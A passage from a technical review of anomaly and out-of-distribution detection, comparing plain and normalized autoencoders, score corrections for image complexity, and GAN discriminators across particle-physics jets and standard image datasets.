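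Finke and colleagues then compared their detectors with a rule that only counts non-zero pixels. None of the networks trained on top jets beat the rule "flag jets with few non-zero pixels". The best of these networks reached an AUROC of 0.704, so the rule's AUROC must be about 0.70 or higher.

The comparison slightly favors the pixel-count rule, because whoever writes it already knows that the anomalies have fewer pixels. But the rule uses one number per jet, while the network receives 1,600. With the fourth root, the network reconstructed top jets slightly better than QCD jets with the same pixel count, but only below about 40 pixels, so most of its success in this direction came from the pixel count.

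Finke and colleagues also changed the error itself by smearing both the input and its reconstruction before comparing them, so that misplacing a bright spot by one pixel added less to the error. On the original images, this raised the AUROC for QCD jets from 0.365 to 0.486, still just below chance, and the AUROC for top jets to 0.928. Smearing combined with the square root gave AUROCs of 0.897 for top jets and 0.623 for QCD jets, the highest sum of any version. But with any of the new brightness scales, the detectors of QCD jets again performed almost exactly like the pixel count.

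### Later tests on the same jets

Two later groups exchanged the normal and anomalous data in the same public collection of simulated jets. Both trained normalized autoencoders, which Yoon and colleagues designed to reconstruct inputs poorly when they are unlike the training data. Dillon, Favaro and colleagues (2022), in *A Normalized Autoencoder for LHC Triggers*, used a code of three numbers, and Das, Ostertag-Henning and colleagues (2026), in *NAE, Statistically*, used six. Both groups blurred the images slightly because only 1 to 2% of the pixels in a jet image are non-zero.

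| Experiment | Type of autoencoder | Numbers in the code | AUROC, top jets as anomalies | AUROC, QCD jets as anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finke and colleagues | Plain | 32 | 0.912 | 0.365 |
| Dillon and colleagues | Plain | 3 | 0.875 | 0.579 |
| Das and colleagues | Plain | 6 | 0.895 | 0.391 |
| Dillon and colleagues | Normalized | 3 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Das and colleagues | Normalized | 6 | 0.904 | 0.807 |

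All three plain autoencoders detected top jets far more easily than QCD jets. Whether detection of QCD jets falls below chance depends on the settings, but the three experiments differ in too many ways to attribute this to the size of the code. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* reports that a plain autoencoder also worked in only one direction on another kind of simulated jet.

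Normalized autoencoders can distinguish QCD jets from top jets whichever type they are trained on, so the failure must come from plain training. Some asymmetry remains, however. Dillon and colleagues found that training collapsed only when they trained on top jets, and even in the successful runs a fraction of the QCD jets had errors typical of top jets. Das and colleagues attribute their lower result for QCD jets to their settings, which they chose so that the network would learn the density of the training data correctly.

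When Das and colleagues switched to the normalized autoencoder, the AUROC in the easy direction rose from 0.895 to 0.904. But at a threshold that catches 20% of the top jets, the false-alarm rate also rose, from 1 in 107 QCD jets to 1 in 75, a loss that the AUROC doesn't reflect. A physicist who can follow up only a few alarms would prefer the plain network for this task. For comparison, a classifier trained on labelled jets of both types reached an AUROC of 0.973.

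Another approach is to score the code instead of the reconstruction. In *Better Latent Spaces for Better Autoencoders*, Dillon, Plehn and colleagues (2021) first trained on an equal mixture of both jet types and checked whether the code separated them, which is a different test because the network sees both types in training. They tried a VAE whose reference distribution had two clusters, hoping for one per jet type. The top jets gathered in one cluster, but the QCD jets spread over both, and the split followed the amount of pixel activity in a jet. Simple measures of activity can therefore dominate a code as well as a reconstruction error. A reference distribution that treats the code as a set of proportions worked better. The 2022 paper on normalized autoencoders lists AUROCs of 0.87 for top jets and 0.75 for QCD jets with this method.

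### Digits and clothes

A similar failure appears in ordinary images. In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) trained VAEs on MNIST (digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes) and tested each on the other dataset. Their main score was an estimate of the likelihood, and they also scored inputs by the VAE's penalty on the code alone. A third score was the average log-likelihood from five networks minus the variance between them, so an input looks more anomalous when its log-likelihood varies more from network to network.

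| Normal data | Anomalies | AUROC of likelihood | AUROC of code penalty | AUROC of five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

The likelihood score separated clothes from digits perfectly after training on digits, but fell below chance after training on clothes. For the network trained on clothes, the likelihood score still reached 1.00 on random noise and 0.92 on notMNIST, a collection of printed letters in many typefaces, but only 0.57 on Omniglot, which contains thinly drawn characters from many alphabets. MNIST and Omniglot images both consist of a few strokes on an empty background, so the failures are concentrated on the kind of images where complexity bias would cause them.

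Choi and colleagues examined the reconstructions to find the cause. The network trained on clothes reproduced clothes well, but its reconstructions of digits were barely recognisable. The reconstruction terms for the two datasets were still about the same size, because digits have far less detail than clothes and are easier to reproduce, which roughly cancelled the effect of the network's poor fit to them. Since the reconstruction term makes up most of the likelihood score, it outweighed the more informative code penalty.

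The form of the reconstruction term may add to the problem. Their decoder predicts the probability that each pixel is white. If the images keep their grey levels, a mid-grey pixel adds at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the reconstruction error even when the prediction is exactly right, while a black or white pixel can add nothing. Clothes contain large grey areas and digits contain few grey pixels, so the lowest error that training could reach would be higher for clothes.

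Choi and colleagues addressed this by multiplying the code penalty by 0.1 during training. The network can then store more about each image, which gives more accurate copies and larger code penalties. They write that this fixed the detector trained on clothes, but they give no AUROCs for the two settings side by side. It is also unclear whether the 0.42 comes from before or after the change. The code penalty figures are better evidence that part of the VAE's objective does mark the digits as anomalous.

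Other methods, including the normalizing flow that Kim and Yoon tested, detect the anomalies in both directions for this pair. *Network Inversion for Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested a classifier with an extra "garbage" class for out-of-distribution inputs on every pairing of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. After training on MNIST digits, the classifier put 89.5% of Fashion-MNIST clothes in the garbage class, and after training on the clothes, it put 90.2% of the digits there. With CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the simpler house numbers were easier to detect. The classifier caught 80.8% of them after training on CIFAR-10, but only 76.6% of CIFAR-10 images after training on SVHN. These figures are detection rates at one setting, not AUROCs, and the classifier also learned from class labels, which an autoencoder does not have.

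### Changing the training images within one dataset

An exchange replaces the entire training set. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) varied which CIFAR-10 images a model trained on. They used the full set, then only the tenth of the images with the lowest likelihood, which were the most complex, and finally the single least likely image. Each time, they ranked all the CIFAR-10 test images by likelihood and compared the order with the original model's, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orders are identical.

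For the flow model Glow, the correlation was 1.00 after training on the complex tenth and still 0.84 to 0.89 after training on one image. For iGPT, which predicts an image piece by piece, it was 0.80 to 0.94 with the complex tenth and 0.94 to 0.96 with one image. Models trained on only a single cluttered photograph still assigned higher likelihood to smooth, empty ones. The order therefore depends little on the number of simple images in the training set.

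The experiment supports the idea that networks largely agree on which images are difficult, whatever they train on. Most of the models tested ranked the images similarly. The exception was DINOv2, whose rankings on CIFAR-10 had almost no correlation with those of most other models. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the images, since DINOv2 had trained on much larger ones. The experiment does not show how often a detector would fail, because it contains no anomalies and uses likelihoods instead of reconstruction errors.

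### What an exchange leaves open

Two datasets always differ in more than complexity. Top jets have more cores than QCD jets, more non-zero pixels and a different spread of brightness. Clothes fill more of the frame than digits and contain more grey. Exchanging the normal and anomalous data reverses all these differences at once, so it can reveal a bias without identifying the property that causes it. Finke and colleagues used the same jets throughout, yet changing the brightness scale was enough to reverse which type was easier for the autoencoder to reconstruct. Which of two datasets is "simpler" therefore depends partly on how the images are prepared.

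A detector can fail the test even if it has learned the distribution of its training data perfectly. Suppose datasets A and B are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 1, respectively. A detector that uses the exact density of its training data will flag the inputs furthest from 0, whichever dataset it trained on. Its AUROC is 0.70 after training on B and 0.30 after training on A. These sum to 1, as they would if the training data had made no difference. This happens because B's values lie where A is densest. Dillon and colleagues expect far less overlap between the two types of jet, and their result of 0.89 for QCD jets supports this, so overlap is a poor explanation for the plain autoencoders' failure.

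Passing the test on one pair of datasets does not guarantee success on another, as Finke and colleagues acknowledge about their own measures. *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs* (2025) also warns that the usual pairs, Fashion-MNIST with MNIST and CIFAR-10 with SVHN, may not represent the full range of cases. Inverted rankings also occur within a single dataset. *Testing the Test* (2026) took nine classes of CIFAR-10 as normal and the tenth as the anomaly, repeated this for every class, and scored the images with three standard detectors that do not use reconstruction. On raw pixels, the detectors ranked some held-out classes correctly and others the wrong way round, so testing only one class could have produced either result.

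## Experiments that correct reconstruction error

Other experiments try to remove one suspected cause of an autoencoder's bias and check whether detection recovers. Recovery supports the explanation unless the correction merely added a second detector. For example, a score that also flags every low-contrast image will catch blank images regardless of why the autoencoder missed them.

### Dividing the error by complexity

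If simple images escape because they are easy to copy, adjusting each error for the image's complexity should expose them. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Assisted Memory Autoencoder for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the score

$$\frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\log(H(x) + 1) + \gamma},$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the copy of $x$ and $H(x)$ is the entropy of the image's pixel values. The entropy is zero if all pixels have the same value and grows as more values occur in more equal shares. The constant $\gamma = 10^{-9}$ only prevents division by zero.

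They first measured entropy and reconstruction error on 10,000 digits and 10,000 natural images, using a separate autoencoder for each dataset, and found a correlation of 0.80. Much of this correlation could come from the difference between the datasets, since natural images have both higher entropy and larger errors than digits.

For the main test, they trained on nine MNIST digits and used the tenth as the anomaly. They applied the division to a plain autoencoder and to their own network, LAMAE. LAMAE with the division is called LAMAE+.

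| Held-out digit | Mean entropy | Plain autoencoder | Plain, divided | LAMAE | LAMAE+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.127 | 0.270 | 0.728 | 0.901 |
| 7 | 1.42 | 0.569 | 0.621 | 0.917 | 0.947 |
| 4 | 1.55 | 0.766 | 0.792 | 0.939 | 0.955 |
| 9 | 1.59 | 0.592 | 0.609 | 0.874 | 0.898 |
| 8 | 1.88 | 0.905 | 0.891 | 0.980 | 0.975 |
| 0 | 1.91 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.988 | 0.985 |
| Average of all ten | 1.62 | 0.718 | 0.739 | 0.933 | 0.957 |

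The AUROC rose for the four digits with the lowest entropy and fell for the two with the highest, as the complexity explanation predicts. But the effect on the plain autoencoder was small. Judging by the mean entropies, the division raises the error of a typical 1 by about half relative to the other digits, and the network still ranked most 1s as more normal than the normal data.

LAMAE made a much larger difference without correcting for complexity. It stores a few prototype codes for each class, predicts the class of an input, and replaces the input's code with a weighted average of that class's prototypes. If it mistakes a 7 for a 9, it has to reconstruct the 7 from the prototypes of 9s. A plain autoencoder can combine features of several digits, and LAMAE's results suggest that this ability accounts for more of the missed digits than low complexity does. But LAMAE needs class labels for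 the normal data.

After training on CIFAR-10, LAMAE+ also had an AUROC of 1.000 on images of a single colour, compared with 0.000 for the plain autoencoder. The formula almost guarantees this result because these images have zero entropy, so the score divides their error by $10^{-9}$, and an error of one millionth becomes 1,000. Only an image reconstructed perfectly, like the flat images in the four-pixel example, would still score zero. On celebrity faces, where the formula has no such advantage, LAMAE+ had an AUROC of 0.595 and the plain autoencoder 0.550.

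Entropy is also a crude measure of difficulty because it ignores where the pixels are. A smooth gradient that uses all 256 grey levels equally has the same entropy as random noise, although it is far easier to copy. Dividing by the entropy would make such a gradient look even more normal.

*READ* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2023) uses compressed file size instead. It measures the error between an image and its copy in a classifier's internal features, then halves this error if the image's file size falls within the range of the training images, leaving out the simplest and the most complex 5%. Images outside this range keep their full error, which is added to their distance from the nearest class.

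This adjustment cut the share of anomalies accepted from 37.6% to 33.3%, averaged over nine datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images. But the adjustment works partly as a second detector, because it raises the relative score of any image with an unusual file size, even a very complex one. It can do little to help detect anomalies of ordinary complexity, because it halves their errors along with those of normal images. The full method still accepted 76.5% of CIFAR-100 images.

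### Subtracting file size in both directions

A correction that removes only the bias towards simple inputs should help when anomalies are simpler than the normal data and do little harm when they are more complex. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) tested this in *The Signal in the Noise*, using the corrected likelihood of Serrà and colleagues, which subtracts an image's compressed size from its negative log-likelihood. Their model was a continuous normalizing flow, which turns an image into noise along a smooth path. The results apply to autoencoders only by analogy, because the score is based on likelihood rather than reconstruction error.

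The last column of the table gives the AUROC of their own score, which tests the noise.

| Normal data | Anomalies | Likelihood | Likelihood minus PNG size | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | 0.910 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.996 |
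| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, subtracting file size raised the sum of the two AUROCs from 1.09 to 1.51. The correction therefore did more than shift the bias from one direction to the other, which supports the complexity explanation. But for SVHN and CelebA, the sum fell from 1.18 to 0.96. After training on CelebA faces, the corrected score ranked nearly all SVHN house numbers as more normal than faces.

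PNG is the likely cause of this failure, since the corrected score is too low for images that PNG compresses poorly. The failure therefore doesn't refute the complexity explanation.

Bomatter and colleagues' own score tests the flow's output instead of measuring complexity. A flow that has learned the normal data should turn a normal image into 3,072 numbers that look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. One statistic tests whether the numbers have the right distribution, and another tests whether they are correlated with each other. Each result is ranked against held-out normal images, and the score is the more extreme of the two.

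They then plotted several scores for CIFAR-10 test images against compressed size and fitted a curve to each plot. The likelihood depended strongly on size, as did a two-sided likelihood test and a method that combines the likelihood with two of its components. The noise test did not show this dependence. The flow had therefore learned something about an image's source that its likelihood obscured.

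Corrupted images give a more controlled comparison, because the subject stays the same. With blurred CIFAR-10 images as the anomalies, the likelihood had an AUROC of 0.20 and the noise test had 0.75. With reduced contrast, the figures were 0.19 and 0.60. Both corruptions simplify an image, and both made it rank as more normal by likelihood.

The noise test wrongly ranks some simple normal images among the highest-scoring inputs, because the flow does not turn large areas of constant background into proper noise, even in CIFAR-10 images.

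### Adding a distance in the bottleneck

An anomaly that the network copies well may still have an unusual code. Denouden and colleagues therefore added the Mahalanobis distance between the input's code $z$ and the mean code $\mu$ of the training data:

$$D_M(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = \frac{D_M(z)}{s_D} + \frac{\text{error}(x)}{s_E}.$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ puts the distance in units of standard deviations, so a shift of a given size matters more in a direction where normal codes vary little. Dividing the two terms by $s_D$ and $s_E$, their standard deviations on held-out normal data, keeps either one from dominating the sum.

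For networks trained only on the digit 2, the AUROC changed as follows:

| Numbers in the code | Error alone | Error plus distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.872 | 0.820 |
| 4 | 0.900 | 0.918 |
| 16 | 0.827 | 0.938 |
| 64 | 0.696 | 0.937 |
| 128 | 0.715 | 0.871 |
| 512 | 0.691 | 0.662 |
| 798 | 0.652 | 0.599 |

The combined score hardly changes as the code grows from 4 to 64 numbers, while reconstruction error alone gets much worse. This fits the idea that a wider code lets the network copy more anomalies but gives many of them codes away from the normal ones. The choice of code size is also less critical with the combined score. The improvement was even larger for the digit 8 with a 64-number code, from 0.596 to 0.896.

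The distance made detection worse when the code was very small or very wide. With a two-number code, it lowered the AUROC for the digit 5 from 0.920 to 0.802. The losses with very wide codes may come from the covariance matrix, which has hundreds of rows and columns but is estimated from the network's roughly 5,000 training images. At the code size where reconstruction error worked best, the distance improved detection for eight of the ten digits.

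Each of these networks trained on a single digit, so one mean was a reasonable summary of its codes. One mean may not be a good summary when the normal data has several classes. Suppose the code is one number and the normal codes form two tight clusters around −3 and 3. Their mean is 0, so an anomaly with the code 0 has a distance of 0, while typical normal inputs are about one standard deviation away. Adding the distance would make the anomaly look more normal relative to them.

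Bouman and Heskes found images that an autoencoder reconstructed well even though their codes lay between the clusters for the digits 0 and 1. Measuring the distance from an image's code to the nearest cluster would help in this example, but not if the clusters touch or an anomaly has the same code as a normal input.

### Raising the error away from the data

The normalized autoencoder changes the training instead of the score. Yoon and colleagues treat the reconstruction error $E(x)$ as an energy, which means that a lower value stands for a higher probability:

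$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\Omega}\exp\!\big(-E(x)/T\big).$$

The temperature $T$ sets the scale, and $\Omega$ is the total that makes the density integrate to 1. Maximising the likelihood of the training data lowers their error, but it must also keep $\Omega$ small by raising the error elsewhere. Computing $\Omega$ would require the error of every possible image, so the method samples images from the model instead. One training step goes like this:

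1. Take a batch of normal images and compute their reconstruction errors.
2. Draw random codes and move them in small steps towards codes whose decoded images the network copies well. Add a little noise at each step so that the codes spread over all the low-error regions.
3. Decode these codes into images and adjust the pixels in the same way, by $x_{t+1} = x_t - (\lambda/T)\nabla_x E(x_t) + \sigma\epsilon_t$, where $\lambda$ is the step size and $\sigma\epsilon_t$ is random noise.
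4. Compute the errors of the sampled images. Update the weights to lower the average error of the normal batch and raise that of the samples.

If the network copies blank images well, the sampler will tend to produce them, and step 4 will raise their error. If the sampler produces a convincing normal image, the two halves of the update roughly cancel. Training settles when the samples have the same distribution as the normal data. The autoencoder generates these samples itself, and they serve the same purpose as a discriminator's negatives.

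Yoon and colleagues prove that a linear normalized autoencoder whose code is at least as long as its input learns the same density as a Gaussian fitted to the data. In the earlier example, the data lie on the diagonal between (−1, −1) and (1, 1), with a tiny amount of scatter to either side. Trained on these data at a temperature of 1, the normalized autoencoder has an error of about 1.5 at (1, 1) and about 15,000 at (100, 100). A plain linear autoencoder with a code of this length copies both points perfectly. The normalized one copies even normal points imperfectly, because its error has to grow along the diagonal.

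Yoon and colleagues compared plain and normalized autoencoders with the same architecture:

| Normal data | Anomalies | Plain | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Constant grey | 0.006 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.175 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.655 | 0.887 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.650 | 0.819 |
| ImageNet, 32 by 32 pixels | Constant grey | 0.005 | 0.966 |
| ImageNet, 32 by 32 pixels | SVHN | 0.102 | 0.985 |
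| ImageNet, 32 by 32 pixels | CelebA | 0.325 | 0.949 |

The normalized network detected nearly all of the grey images, even though they were as simple as before. Low complexity therefore makes reconstruction error likely to fail as a score when training does not constrain the error away from the data, but it does not make failure inevitable. This supports the theoretical explanation.

The method also fixed failures that have less to do with complexity. On MNIST with one digit held out and no class labels, the average AUROC rose from 0.677 to 0.955, and the AUROC for the digit 1 rose from 0.131 to 0.919. For images that join halves of two different digits, AUROC rose from 0.761 to 0.992.

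The improvement depends on the sampler. When Yoon and colleagues replaced step 2 with either of two standard ways to start the sampling, the average on the held-out digits was 0.679 or 0.682, no better than plain training. One method starts from training images and takes only a few steps, so it never reaches distant regions where the error is low. The other mostly continues from the previous samples, sometimes restarts from noise, and also gave a poor estimate of the density in a two-dimensional test. So training has to find the non-normal images that the network copies well and raise their error, rather than raise the error of just any non-normal images.

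The CIFAR-10 results are slightly less impressive because Yoon and colleagues chose their models' settings by testing on MNIST digits padded to 32 by 32 pixels. These digits are simple anomalies themselves, so testing on them may have favoured settings that work well on grey images and house numbers.

A perfectly trained normalized autoencoder would rank inputs by likelihood, yet likelihood fails as an out-of-distribution score on simple images in models such as Glow. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the structure of those other models causes this failure, not likelihood itself. Another possibility is that the normalized autoencoder detects anomalies well without estimating the density accurately.

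### Unstable training and the Wasserstein version

The CMS Collaboration at CERN ran into trouble when it trained normalized autoencoders on particle jets. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, the normal data are simulated jets from collisions that produce pairs of top quarks. The anomalies are hypothetical semivisible jets, in which some of the particles are dark matter and escape the detector. The network compresses eight measurements per jet into a six-number code.

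A plain autoencoder improved early in training, but then its AUROC fell to about 0.5 while its error on normal jets kept shrinking. Bottlenecks of two to five dimensions gave similar results, so bottleneck width was not the cause.

Normalized training failed in another way. Its loss is the average error on normal jets minus the average error on sampled jets. Once the first term stops falling, the network can still reduce the loss by raising the second without limit. Large errors then produce large gradients, which push the samples to the edge of the allowed range, where they give no information about which jets the network copies well. Yoon and colleagues had added a penalty on large sample errors to prevent this.

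The collaboration first used the logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine of the difference between the two averages as the loss, which is smallest when the averages are equal. Training became stable, and the AUROC rose until about 4,000 passes through the data, then fell even though the averages stayed equal. The averages can be equal when the normal and sampled jets are not alike, and here the network had learned to copy a region larger than the normal data, with about the same average error throughout.

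Neither average indicated this, and stopping at the best AUROC would have required labelled anomalies. But the Wasserstein distance between the normal and sampled jets, which is the smallest average distance the samples would have to be moved to turn them into the normal jets, rose sharply when detection began to fail. The collaboration therefore made it the loss. The weights affect this loss only through the sampling, so each update must backpropagate through all ten sampling steps.

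With this loss, the AUROC was highest where the distance was smallest, so the distance can be used to decide when to stop training, without any anomalies. Detection was at least as good as with the earlier normalized versions. It was equally good when every hidden layer was wider than the input, so a detector does not need a bottleneck if its training controls the reconstruction error on inputs away from the data.

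The collaboration also swapped the two kinds of jet, and the network trained on semivisible jets could identify top jets as anomalies. Its AUROC started high by chance, fell as the network learned the rough shape of the data, and then recovered. This result is good evidence that the method works in both directions, but weaker evidence about complexity bias, because the plain autoencoder performed near chance even in the original direction.

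### Reconstruction by diffusion models

A diffusion model can also reconstruct an image by removing noise that has been added to it. The reconstruction error is the difference between the result and the original. Adding more noise is somewhat like narrowing a bottleneck, because it destroys details that the model must then fill in from what it learned in training.

There is no obvious reason this would remove complexity bias. The model can restore a blank image by averaging away the noise, but it cannot recover lost details exactly, so simple anomalies should still be harder to detect unless the score corrects for complexity. This argument is based only on the mechanism, and only a test with the datasets swapped could show how large the effect is.

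Resizing images can distort the results of such a test. Bomatter and colleagues cite DiffPath, a diffusion detector that scores the path between an image and noise instead of a reconstruction. Its AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from CelebA was 0.999 when its developers enlarged the lower-resolution images, but 0.502 when they shrank the higher-resolution ones. Enlarging an image blurs it, and the detector had apparently responded to the blur.

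### Costs

Correcting the score takes little computation. Entropy and file size are quick to compute, and the Mahalanobis distance needs only one mean and one covariance matrix from the training data. Normalized training takes longer because every update requires sampling. In the version that uses the Wasserstein distance, computing that distance takes about 90% of the time for each batch and can make training ten times slower than for an ordinary normalized autoencoder. Once trained, both kinds of normalized autoencoder run as fast as a plain autoencoder.

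The Wasserstein version may also be hard to use on images. The collaboration notes that in $d$ dimensions, the error in estimating the distance from $n$ samples can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/d}$. At that rate, halving the error takes $2^d$ times as many samples, which is 256 times as many for eight measurements per jet and about $10^{236}$ times as many for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The collaboration suggests averaging distances along single directions instead, which avoids this problem.

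Normalized autoencoders also need careful tuning. In shorter runs with the digit 9 held out, Yoon and colleagues' usual settings reached an AUROC of 0.957. This fell to 0.839 when they dropped the search over codes and the reuse of earlier samples, and to 0.662 when they no longer confined the codes to a sphere. In a separate comparison, skipping the initial training as a plain autoencoder gave an AUROC of 0.552. A user without labelled anomalies could not measure these differences. The CMS Collaboration tuned its sampler partly by the AUROC on semivisible jets, but it rejected settings with a higher AUROC if the samples did not match the normal data.

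Some corrections make the network worse at handling normal data. Yoon and colleagues point out that a memory of prototypes can produce large errors on unfamiliar but normal inputs, and a wrong class prediction in LAMAE would do the same. In one version of their method, Jiang and colleagues retrained the classifier, which lowered its accuracy from 94.85% to 94.62% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.83% to 75.08% on CIFAR-100.

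## Experiments with GAN discriminators

Training a normalized autoencoder includes a search for unfamiliar inputs that the network copies well, but ordinary GAN training has no comparable search. The discriminator learns to reject the generator's samples, and its score on other unfamiliar inputs can be high or low. Several groups have measured how well plain discriminators detect out-of-distribution inputs, and others have tried to improve them by changing the examples they learn to reject.

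### Plain discriminators

Choi and colleagues trained Wasserstein GANs on the same datasets as their VAEs, and on CIFAR-10. After 20,000 updates of the generator, they froze it and trained the discriminator for another 4,000 steps, to bring it closer to the best possible discriminator for that generator. They then used its output as the score. These are the AUROCs of single discriminators:

| Anomalies | Trained on MNIST | Trained on Fashion-MNIST | Trained on CIFAR-10 |
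|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 0.94 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.82 | – | – |
| MNIST | – | 0.45 | – |
| notMNIST (printed letters) | 0.93 | 0.18 | – |
| Omniglot (thin characters) | 0.53 | 0.19 | – |
| SVHN | – | – | 0.68 |
| CelebA | – | – | 0.57 |
| ImageNet, 32 by 32 pixels | – | – | 0.49 |

The discriminator trained on clothes scored noise images as more normal than images of clothes. This is the opposite of complexity bias, because noise is about as complex as an image can be, and autoencoders usually detect it easily. The two types of noise look very similar to a person, but the discriminator trained on digits scored one as less normal than digits and the other as more normal.

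These results fit the theory, since even the optimal discriminator can miss some out-of-distribution inputs. An AUROC of 0 means that the score separates the two groups perfectly, so a rule that flags unusually high scores as well as low ones, like that of Haloui and colleagues, would have detected the noise. It would not have helped much in detecting digits among clothes, because the scores overlapped.

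Choi and colleagues trained models on digits and tested them with clothes as the out-of-distribution inputs, then swapped the two. The two AUROCs for their VAEs' likelihoods add up to 1.42, while those for their discriminators add up to only 1.27, so the discriminators' scores apparently depended less on the training data. They also scored inputs by the variance between several discriminators, but the Fashion-MNIST figures for this method are identical in all eight rows to those for the VAE's code penalty. This suggests a copying error, so these figures can't be used to judge the method.

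Choi and colleagues trained four GANs on two-dimensional points from one Gaussian and then trained the discriminators for 10,000 more steps. Each discriminator learned a different boundary, and none enclosed the data, so each would miss outliers on some sides of the data. *Quantum enhanced ensemble GANs for anomaly detection in continuous biomanufacturing* (2025) gives the same reason for using several discriminators: one discriminator learns one boundary against one generator's outputs, which is usually not enough to detect varied anomalies.

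GAN discriminators are also hard to train. *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control* (2025) used a discriminator's output directly to judge whether a powered ankle brace was receiving familiar data. To stop the discriminator from overpowering the generator, the researchers gave it fewer updates, a lower learning rate and a limit on how steeply its output could change. The GAN was still sensitive to these choices and did worse than ensembles of other networks.

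### Discriminators trained with class labels

Kliger and Fleishman got much better results, but they used a different type of discriminator. It had one output for each class of normal data and one more for generated images, so it had to learn to tell a 3 from an 8 as well as a real digit from a fake. They trained the generator with feature matching. Their score was the ratio of the probability that an input is real to the probability that it is fake.

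Kliger and Fleishman trained a GAN discriminator on nine MNIST digits at a time and used the tenth as the anomaly. The mean AUROC was 0.971, ranging from 0.936 for the digit 4 to 0.992 for the digit 0. In similar tests by Yoon and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, plain autoencoders trained without labels had mean AUROCs of 0.677 and 0.718. These autoencoders ranked most 1s as more normal than the normal digits, whereas Kliger and Fleishman's discriminator had an AUROC of 0.982 on the 1s.

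Nearly all of this advantage over autoencoders seems to come from the class labels rather than the GAN. Kliger and Fleishman also trained an ordinary classifier with the same architecture and no generator, and scored each input by the entropy of its class probabilities, which is high when the probabilities are spread across classes. The classifier's mean AUROC was 0.964, and its AUROC on the 1s was 0.984.

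After training on CIFAR-10, they tested each of the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100 separately. The discriminator's AUROC ranged from 0.738 for one of the two vehicle categories to 0.893 for trees. The categories overlap slightly with CIFAR-10 (buses resemble trucks, for example), which lowers the AUROC of any detector. The average over the 20 categories was 0.805 for the discriminator and 0.791 for the classifier's entropy. The GAN helped most with trees, where the classifier reached 0.826, but gave slightly worse results for people, food containers and a few other categories.

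### Data complexity and generated images

Reconstruction error tends to become a weaker detector as the normal data grow more complex, and the same may be true of discriminators. In *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) studied a related question, how well discriminators can spot generated images. They trained a diffusion model on each of 19 datasets, with all images at 32 by 32 pixels, and then trained separate networks to tell each model's outputs from real images. They measured a dataset's complexity by its size after PNG compression, as a share of its raw size.

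The table gives the percentage of images that the discriminators classified correctly, where guessing gives 50%. The average covers six discriminators, ranging in size from one with about 40,000 weights to a ResNet-18, an image classifier pre-trained on ImageNet and retrained for this task.

| Dataset | Complexity | Average | Smallest network | Retrained ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.16 | 81.7 | 80.3 | 96.0 |
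| Fashion-MNIST | 0.40 | 76.3 | 72.6 | 94.8 |
| SVHN | 0.53 | 98.0 | 92.7 | 100.0 |
| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 0.54 | 98.8 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.70 | 89.1 | 57.7 | 99.9 |
| OrganAMNIST (organ scans) | 0.72 | 80.4 | 72.1 | 96.8 |
| Food101 (meals) | 0.75 | 84.8 | 57.7 | 99.9 |

Average accuracy peaked on datasets of medium complexity. Aczel and colleagues explain that a generator learns simple data almost perfectly and so makes few mistakes, while the variety of complex data makes its mistakes harder to detect. The explanation for complex data holds mainly for small networks. The retrained ResNet was almost perfect on CIFAR-10 and Food101, so the generator had made mistakes that a larger discriminator could detect. Colour also confounds the comparison, since the five datasets with the lowest averages are all greyscale.

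The study bears on OOD detection only indirectly, because the discriminators only had to reject generated images. Its results for simple data support the worry that a near-perfect generator leaves a discriminator with little to learn. Its results for complex data are harder to apply to OOD detection. On the organ scans, accuracy rose with resolution, which Aczel and colleagues attribute to errors in the fine detail of the generated images. A real photograph of something unfamiliar has no such errors, so a discriminator that relies on them could be useless for detecting anomalies even if it detects generated images very well.

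### Negatives at the edge of the data

If a good generator ruins the discriminator, one remedy is to give the generator a different goal. Ngo, Winarto and colleagues (2019), in *Fence GAN*, train it to produce samples around the boundary of the normal data. Averaged over a batch, the generator minimises

$$\log\big|\alpha - D(G(z))\big| + \frac{\beta}{\text{mean distance of the samples from their centre}}.$$

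The first term is lowest when the discriminator gives a sample the score $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1 that defines the fence. A sample deep inside the normal data scores higher than $\alpha$ and one far outside scores lower, so both raise the loss. The second term pushes the samples apart, because otherwise they could all gather at one point on the fence. The discriminator minimises

$$-\log D(x) - \gamma\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big),$$

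where a $\gamma$ below 1 makes errors on real data cost more than errors on generated data.

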